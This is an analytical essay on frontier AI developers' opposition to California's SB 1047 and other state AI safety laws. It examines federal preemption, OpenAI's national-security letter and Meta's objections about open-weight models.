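# National-security and patchwork arguments in AI companies' opposition to state AI safety bills

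## What SB 1047 required and how federal law can override state law

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, several of them have opposed state laws on catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large damage. The dispute began in earnest with California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook and publishes the Llama models, opposed the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for amendments and then gave it qualified support. The opponents' arguments have since reappeared in Congress, the White House and other state capitals, and most of them are versions of three main ones.

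The national-security argument is that catastrophic AI risks threaten the whole country and only the federal government has the authority and expertise to regulate them. One such risk is that a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Under this argument, states should leave regulation to Congress and the federal agencies that already deal with such weapons.

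Proponents of the patchwork argument say that a developer offering one model nationwide would have to obey up to fifty differing laws, and that this burden would outweigh any protection the laws bring, so they want one national rule to replace them. President Trump called for the same thing in November 2025, asking for "one Federal Standard" in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

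Proponents of the China argument say that state rules slow American developers and let Chinese developers, who mostly work beyond the states' reach, catch up or pull ahead. They add that falling behind would do military as well as commercial harm, so a state safety law could leave Americans less safe.

### Why states can regulate AI companies

A US state does not need federal permission to regulate a company that does business there. The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the general power to protect residents' health and safety. Law professors interviewed for E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* said states may regulate unless Congress passes a law that stops them. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models.

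The Constitution can limit state laws even when Congress does nothing. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this a restriction on the states, called the dormant commerce clause. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the case law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives a dormant commerce clause challenge unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Critics of state AI laws, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, prefer an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

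*Pike* concerned an Arizona rule that required growers to pack their Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state. The Court noted that the rule was not safety legislation, an area where it had long accepted local rules. Bullock thinks the state laws on frontier AI would probably survive under either test, because courts usually leave it to legislatures to judge whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens. A law that exempted in-state developers and burdened everyone else would be more vulnerable, but SB 1047 had no such exemption, and the developers it would have burdened most were Californian.

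### Preemption, moratoriums and executive orders

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer this from the federal law's structure and purpose. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Preemption*, courts draw that inference when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose. If Congress ordered developers to keep the results of biological-weapons tests secret and a state ordered them to publish those results, no developer could comply with both, and the federal law would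 override the state's even without a preemption clause. Courts sometimes also find that federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

With express preemption, Congress can choose how much state law to displace and for how long. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would displace state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. As the Washington Legal Foundation describes it, the bill would leave in place state laws of general application and state laws on how people deploy and use AI products. The effect of a preemption proposal therefore depends on which state laws it displaces and what federal duties, if any, replace them.

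In 2025, the House version of a large budget bill contained a moratorium, Section 43201(c), that would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. Legally, this was express preemption, since Congress would have enacted it. Hung (2026) stresses in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that, unlike ordinary preemption, which overrides state laws that conflict with a federal rule, the clause would have barred state laws whatever their content, with no federal oversight in their place. The Senate removed the clause by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

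Hung also argues that such a broad ban strained the constitutional limits on preemption. This argument has some basis but is easy to overstate. Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because it commanded the states and set no rule for private parties. The same opinion, however, approved of the federal airline deregulation law, which is worded like a command to the states but in effect gives airlines a right to be free of certain state rules. A court could well have read the AI moratorium the same way.

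An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and has much less force than a statute. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed one that criticized a patchwork of state AI laws and called for a national standard. The order did not preempt those laws, although some headlines suggested it had. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by order and that Congress has not delegated one. Bullock points out that the order did not even purport to preempt them. Instead, it directed the Justice Department to sue states and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with disfavored laws. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal transparency standard. A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress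 has given the agency authority to issue it, so an order can start a process that ends in preemption but cannot supply that authority.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, first set out the idea in SB 294 in September 2023. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described it as an "intent bill," meant to draw comments before full drafting. SB 1047 followed in February 2024, sponsored by three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener did not claim that a state was the ideal regulator, but he told startup founders that he had no confidence the federal government would act, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. He also noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal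 President Biden's executive order on AI.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models." Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The bill therefore did not cover startups that trained small models or spent little adapting large ones, though they might still depend on models made by companies it did cover.

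The bill's term for catastrophic risk was "critical harm." It covered:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
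- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Most of the developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant halting the training and operation of the model and of every copy under the developer's control. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's machines, though the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm did cover modified copies.

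The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and limiting catastrophic risk, which companies now usually call a safety framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It had to describe the tests, account for what others might do to the model after training, and state the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

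SB 1047 also required each developer, starting in 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

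The whistleblower provisions went further than existing California law, which mainly protects employees who report a violation of law. Under SB 1047, an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could report it to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI as a governance researcher, told The Markup that such a rule would have prevented or exposed a breach of safety procedure he said he witnessed in 2022, when Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about this part of the bill in their letters to lawmakers.

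The attorney general was mainly responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop a violation. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. A developer's central duty was to take reasonable care, and it was not automatically liable when someone did harm with its model. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

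Several clauses tied the bill to federal policy. Developers had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests AI models, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. State audit rules had to be consistent with the institute's guidance. The bill's requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. More broadly, under Section 22609, the chapter "does not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law."

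### The August 2024 amendments and the votes

The state Senate passed an earlier, harsher version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. It would have created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications, and made lying in those certifications perjury. More than 130 startup founders warned in a letter circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The warning was effective, but it was wrong, as Wiener said at the time, because the criminal penalty was for false statements to the state.

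In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments that the Los Angeles Times (2024) described as an attempt to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley. The amendments replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, and gave some of its work to an existing agency and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties before harm had occurred, unless a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

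The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 members in favor and 16 against. The figure usually given is 49–15, which Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Both counts exceed the 41 votes needed to pass. The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 29 votes to 9, as Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

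### The state laws that followed

After the veto, state legislators introduced narrower bills. California and New York then enacted what Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) calls the nation's most stringent safety restrictions on AI developers. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which adds annual independent audits.

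## OpenAI's 2024 letter: frontier risk as a national-security matter

OpenAI declared its opposition to SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, a week before the Assembly voted. In a letter to Senator Wiener, copied to Governor Newsom, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that frontier models are a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate them (OpenAI, 2024). The Assembly Appropriations Committee had already approved the August amendments, which removed the powerful new regulator in the earlier version, so Kwon objected to the remaining provisions for enforcement by the state attorney general and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

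### Kwon's argument

Kwon's first premise was that CBRN harms have national-security implications, which few people would dispute. A pathogen released in Oakland would spread to other states, and the federal government would handle any military response or dealings with foreign governments.

Kwon's second premise was that certain federal bodies have the resources and knowledge to manage a crisis and its international consequences. He listed those he thought best placed to manage CBRN risks: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council, the defense and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department, which houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute.

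Kwon then argued that state regulation would do harm because qualified people are scarce, and states competing for them would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies," leaving the country with a weaker and more fragmented policy. He concluded that the federal government, not the states, must regulate frontier models. He added that a clear federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China, and that the federal government is the main regulator of the telephone and the internet, to which he compared AI.

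This conclusion is much broader than its premises. Kwon's points about agencies and expertise concerned CBRN risks, but SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight. He could have made a similar case about cyberattacks, where federal agencies also have expertise, but he did not. He also moved quickly from managing a crisis to regulating a company. California proposed that developers test their models before release, which is mostly the developers' own job. It did not propose to run the response to a biological attack.

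Kwon suggested that states write targeted laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and that they help build data centers and power plants. Elsewhere in the letter he opposed a patchwork of state laws, but fifty different deepfake laws would also be a patchwork. His reason for accepting state rules on deepfakes but not on catastrophic risk therefore has to be the national-security argument.

### The federal bills OpenAI supported

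The case for states standing aside depends partly on what the federal government was doing. Kwon pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order, voluntary commitments by OpenAI and other developers to the White House, and what he called a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models." He named three bills that OpenAI supported.

The first was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate on December 18, 2024, the last action listed in U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Neither chamber passed it, and it expired with that Congress a few weeks later, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the bill on February 26, 2026. As Young's office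 describes it in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version would authorize the renamed institute, CAISI, to develop voluntary standards with companies and build test facilities with the national laboratories. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) presents the bill as an effort to secure American leadership in AI.

The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a program to widen researchers' access to tools for AI work. A House committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. A group of senators had reintroduced their version that April, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

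Kwon's third example, the NSF AI Education Act, would pay for scholarships and training through the National Science Foundation. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in 2024 (*Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Cantwell-Moran Bills to Boost AI Education*), and Cantwell and Senator Jerry Moran had to reintroduce it in 2026.

By the middle of 2026, nearly two years after the letter, none of the three bills had become law. One dealt with voluntary standards, another with research resources and the third with education, so calling them bills to regulate frontier models was inaccurate. Their passage would have changed little for this dispute, because none would have required OpenAI to test a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident.

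The executive order was stronger evidence for Kwon, though he described it mainly as a set of voluntary commitments. It did require developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Kwon could not have known in August 2024 that this would happen, but the Republican platform had promised it. An executive order is a weak reason for a state legislature not to act, because the next president can cancel it.

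### Replies from Wiener and from former employees

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill." This is close to right. Kwon did mention the bill's safety and security protocols, the powers it gave the attorney general, and its board, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and never argued that a test or a shutdown capability was unreasonable or impossible to carry out.

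Wiener went further and took this as a sign that OpenAI considered the core of the bill workable. That inference is weaker, because a company that thinks a state should not legislate at all has no need to address the bill's individual provisions.

Other opponents objected to specific provisions of the bill. Two days after Kwon's letter, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, published a letter from an industry coalition. The coalition objected that computing providers would have to collect personal data about prospective customers, and that "critical harms" was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. The second complaint omits the bill's threshold, under which a phishing campaign would have counted only if it led to mass casualties or to damage on the order of $500 million. Still, a legislator could have answered both complaints with an amendment, whereas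 Kwon's objection gave Wiener no provision to amend.

Wiener repeated that federal action would be ideal but that he doubted Congress would act. He gave the example of data privacy, where California passed its own law while Congress failed to pass a national one. If the state had followed OpenAI's reasoning, he argued, Californians would have had no protection for their data.

Wiener also cited support from two national-security figures. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He called SB 1047 a balanced proposal that picked up where Biden's order had left off. Andrew Weber had highly relevant experience with CBRN weapons as the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Both men had left government and spoke only for themselves, and their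 support does not show that California had the expertise to enforce the bill well. But it is evidence against the idea that people who had worked on these weapons would naturally see a state law as a threat to national security.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They called the federal efforts that Kwon had cited "woefully inadequate" because the bills neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Both men had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it on safety, so they were hardly neutral, but anyone can confirm this charge by reading the three bills. They also pointed out that Congress could still preempt California's law if it ever acted, which is a good answer to anyone who prefers federal rules. They noted that Anthropic shared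 their worry that Congress would not act in time.

They also complained of inconsistency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly asked for regulation. In his written statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called regulation of AI essential. He proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, with testing before release and publication of the results. He was blunter at the hearing on May 16, 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Asked what rules he would write, Altman said he would create a new agency that could grant licenses and take them away, set specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and require independent audits. He suggested that a model able to help create novel biological agents should fall above the threshold.

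SB 1047 would have required audits and tests, but developers would not have needed a license or a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that supporters thought the bill merely formalized voluntary commitments most developers had already made.

OpenAI can fairly reply that opposing a state bill did not contradict Altman, because he was speaking to Congress about federal rules. But the company was now asking for weaker federal rules. In 2023 Altman wanted licenses, mandatory tests and audits. Kwon asked for none of these in his four-page letter on why the federal government should regulate frontier models.

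### Does national security take the subject away from the states?

Kwon argued in his letter that federal regulation would be better, not that SB 1047 was unlawful. He cited no statute or court decision that reserves AI safety to the federal government. Politicians and commentators often confused the two claims, which is easy to do when an argument is framed in terms of "national security", because the Constitution gives war and foreign affairs to the federal government.

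However, states share responsibility for protecting residents from mass violence. They prosecute murder and bombings, and California's penal code already makes it a crime to make or possess a weapon of mass destruction. Kwon's comparison with the telephone and the internet also supports his argument less than he suggested. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the federal government authority over interstate telephone service but left states authority over service within their borders, and California has passed its own laws on internet privacy and net neutrality.

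Some opponents recognized that Congress would have to pass a law to override California's bill. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in the newsletter From the New World, contains a draft of such a law, including a finding that the expertise to regulate national-security concerns "rests with the government of the United States."

Nuclear power is the best precedent for Kwon's position. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety, except for limited powers Congress has given to the states. California cannot set its own radiation-safety standards for building a reactor, even if it thinks the federal ones are too weak. But the Court drew this rule from the Atomic Energy Act and the system Congress had built on it, not from the danger of the technology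 alone. Under that system, a federal commission licenses commercial reactors, inspects them and can order them to close.

States kept some authority even here. In the same case, the Court upheld a California law that halted new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's stated purpose was economic. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under Oklahoma law against a company that processed plutonium. So a company with a federal license to handle a material as dangerous as plutonium can still owe damages under state law for handling it carelessly. SB 1047's central duty, reasonable care, belongs to the same legal tradition.

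Congress made a different choice for chemical plants, whose stocks terrorists might steal or release. Under the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses and write security plans, much as SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety and security protocols. The statute (6 U.S.C. § 626) expressly let states adopt stricter security rules unless there was an actual conflict with the federal ones. Congress evidently did not think that a terrorist threat made state regulation improper. It let the program lapse in July 2023, so the main federal security program for chemicals, the "C" in CBRN, had no legal authority when Kwon wrote his letter thirteen months later.

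These two cases show that Congress can reserve the regulation of a national-security risk for the federal government or share it with the states. In 2024 it had done neither for frontier AI. At Altman's hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a federal commission, and he asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman answered that OpenAI had been calling for this. If Congress had set up such an agency, Kwon's demand that states keep out would have had the same basis as the nuclear rule. Without one, he was asking to exclude the states and offering no federal license in exchange.

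### Which duties needed federal expertise?

The argument from expertise is better than the argument from authority, and it is worth checking closely against what SB 1047 would have required.

Most of the duties did not require classified information. A developer does not need a security clearance to write down its testing plan, keep the ability to shut down its own model, hire an auditor or report a theft within 72 hours. A state lawyer does not need one to check whether the company published its plan and followed it. Defending a model against a foreign intelligence service is harder, and classified warnings about that service's methods would help, but developers would need those warnings from federal agencies with or without a California law.

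Classified knowledge matters in testing models for CBRN capabilities, but much more for some weapons than for others. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even when someone outside government comes up with it. A developer therefore cannot properly grade a model's answers about bomb design without help from people who hold that information, and California's attorney general could not check the grades. Kwon's point is sound for nuclear weapons, but in biology much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and university laboratories, and a company can hire biologists to judge whether a model gives dangerous help.

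OpenAI had already done work of this kind, which Altman's written testimony presented as the company's own practice. He said the company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that outside experts probed the model for, among other things, information on the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. Employees of the leading developers also wrote, in a public statement on SB 1047 reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), that it was "feasible and appropriate" for these companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harms. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI.

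The bill also left room for federal expertise. Developers had to consider the AI Safety Institute's guidance, and nothing in the text prevented them from asking a federal agency to run the nuclear tests. The state board would have had at least one member with CBRN expertise and another with expertise in critical-infrastructure cybersecurity, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047*. One expert on a part-time board could not replace a weapons laboratory, but the board's job was to set thresholds and issue guidance, not to evaluate each model.

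Kwon could have pressed two weaknesses in the bill. If the attorney general had sued over a failed nuclear safeguard, the case might have depended on evidence that only the federal government held and could refuse to release. The attorney general could also demand unredacted protocols, and a detailed account of how a model might help to build a weapon would be unsafe to keep on an ordinary office server. Legislators could have dealt with the second problem by setting rules for secure storage and access, but Kwon did not propose this.

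Kwon's worry about scarce talent was a stronger objection to the earlier bill than to the amended one. The Frontier Model Division would have needed technical staff, whereas the amended bill required nine board members, some support for them and lawyers in the attorney general's office. The private auditors would have drawn on the same small pool of experts, which is a fair concern, but so would the auditors Altman had asked Congress to require. Kwon gave no estimate of how many people California might hire away from federal agencies. Frontier developers were surely the larger competitors, since they pay far more than any government.

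### Representative Lofgren's objections

Kwon drew support from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House Science Committee. In a letter of August 7, she had asked Wiener to set the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy," that standardized tests for critical harm did not exist, and that the NIST guidance on which the bill relied had not yet appeared. These reasons are in tension with Kwon's argument that California should stay out because federal bodies, including NIST, had the expertise. If Lofgren was right, that expertise had largely yet to be developed.

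Lofgren also thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks while ignoring present ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, and she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could contribute to mass casualties. Members of California's congressional delegation, including Nancy Pelosi, argued similarly when they urged Newsom to veto the bill. Mission Local later recalled that they had also called the bill's concerns "hypothetical." Kwon cited Lofgren and the delegation with approval, although his own argument assumed that CBRN risks were serious enough to occupy the National Security Council.

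*California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, combines both views. It claims that the danger is highly contested and that, if it is real, the federal government should deal with it. These claims are consistent, but the second repeats the national-security argument and depends on the federal government actually dealing with the danger.

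Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11 that the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, rather than science-fiction scenarios. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. On deepfakes and discrimination, he answered that California's legislature handles problems one bill at a time and that some thirty other AI bills were moving through it that session. The Nation (2024) made the same point by comparing the objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

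On standards, Wiener noted that NIST had just published detailed draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models, and argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. Lofgren had the stronger factual point, since a draft is not a standard and nobody in 2024 could say with confidence what a sufficient test for biological risk looked like. Her conclusion is less convincing. The final bill required developers only to consider federal guidance, and a duty of reasonable care becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. Courts have long applied that duty to new technologies. The drawback is that a developer would not have known in advance exactly how much testing a court would find sufficient.

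Lofgren was wrong about the shutdown provision. She feared it would require developers to be able to turn off any AI system at any time, which would scare away anyone building a product on an open-weight model. Wiener pointed out that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. Lofgren also worried more broadly that the liability rules would discourage companies from releasing open models at all. Meta pressed this argument much harder.

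### Would companies leave California?

Kwon warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and he quoted Lofgren's fear that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California." The usual reply is stronger against some of these predictions than others.

Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. This is a decisive answer to the threat to incorporate elsewhere. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would have had the same duties as long as it sold its models to Californians. Moving research staff would not have changed those duties either, because they did not depend on where engineers worked. A founder might still have left out of irritation or fear of what California would pass next, but the bill gave no legal advantage to anyone who left.

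A developer could escape the rule that Wiener relied on only by leaving the California market, because the rule covers everyone who does business in the state. Developers do sometimes forgo a large market, and Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced model in Europe, which she blamed on European rules. But California has the largest economy of any state and is home to many of the software companies that buy access to frontier models. Withholding models there would also have been awkward for OpenAI, whose offices are in the state.

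OpenAI had made a similar threat in May 2023, when Altman said it might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited this episode when they called the fear of an exodus "contrived." Wiener recalled that technology companies had also predicted departures over California's privacy law, and that these had not happened. Neither precedent proves that no company would have left over SB 1047, which carried larger penalties for a small number of firms. But Kwon made his prediction on behalf of a company that knew its own plans, and he did not write that OpenAI would leave.

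## Meta's case against SB 1047: open models and Chinese competition

OpenAI's letter barely addressed the bill's individual duties, but Meta had criticized several of them two months earlier. In June 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes the letter as Meta's first public opposition to state AI regulation.

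Sherman's main concern was open-weight models. Meta's Llama models were the leading American ones, with more than 300 million downloads by that August, according to The Markup. In a sentence quoted by Lacourt (2024), in *[US] Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, Sherman wrote that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that startups use, "rely on standards that do not exist, and introduce regulatory fragmentation."

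Sherman was right that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for, an objection Representative Lofgren also raised that August. But Meta had just promised to do similar work without them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and fifteen other companies pledged to define the level of severe risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta could reasonably see a difference between a pledge it would interpret itself and a duty that a court would interpret, but that is an objection to enforcement, which better benchmarks would only partly have met.

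Sherman also warned that the bill would hurt small businesses. Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were true, but Sherman was worried about startups that used Llama, not startups that the bill would regulate. If Meta stopped publishing its best models, startups that could not afford to train their own would have to rent a closed model or use a weaker open one. The harm to startups therefore depended on whether the bill would have stopped Meta from publishing those models.

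Meta showed little interest in a compromise. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company shared Wiener's goals but called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix," according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta declined to discuss the August amendments.

### Which arguments were Meta's own

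Meta itself made the patchwork argument, under the name "regulatory fragmentation." Sherman's summary doesn't mention China or any special federal authority over catastrophic risk, but other opponents made those arguments. In a May letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), an industry coalition treated frontier AI as a federal matter and asked legislators to let NIST finish its standards first.

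Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that the bill's critics thought it could "let China take the lead in AI development." She attributed this view to the critics as a group, who included Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development." Google complained in its own letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment."

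Meta also worked through the AI Alliance, a coalition it had launched with IBM. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the Alliance argued that the bill would penalize companies for opening their models, even though these companies have little or no control over a model once someone downloads it. When the bill reached the governor, the Alliance supported a veto.

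In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited China in defending open weights in general. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. This argument supports Meta's case against SB 1047 only if the bill would have forced Meta to close its models. It also omits a drawback of open weights, which is that Chinese developers can download American models without stealing anything. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for military use.

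Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial interest. He said that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models, and that sharing its data center designs had saved it billions of dollars because suppliers standardized on them. Free Llama models could bring similar savings while undercutting OpenAI's main product. Meta's commercial interest does not make its objection wrong, and organizations with much less money at stake raised it too. Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, supported the bill's aims but feared that it would harm open-source developers.

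### Why the duties weighed more on open-weight developers

A company with a closed model runs it on servers it owns or rents, so it can refuse a customer's request, look for patterns of abuse, cancel accounts and repair a faulty safeguard overnight. If it learns after release that the model gives real help with nerve agents, it can withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up these options, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a private machine that the company cannot see or reach.

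Users can also undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and doing so takes only a little fine-tuning. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared the data needed for fine-tuning with the data used to train GPT-4. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training, though the change in behavior need not be a dangerous one.

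Under the June version of SB 1047, people who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". Below that level, the original developer remained responsible. The committee broadly supported the bill, but it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety over so wide a range of fine-tuning, and concluded in its analysis that "it is not clear that this is possible."

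An open-weight developer therefore had to find out before release what its model could do after someone had stripped out the refusals, while a closed developer could partly leave that work until later. If the open model could help kill thousands of people, no monitoring would reduce the risk. Two companies with equally capable models could owe the same duty of care, but one would be free to sell access behind safeguards and the other would be unable to publish its model. Understanding AI's July 2024 explainer, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, concluded that Meta's only way to comply might be to keep its weights private.

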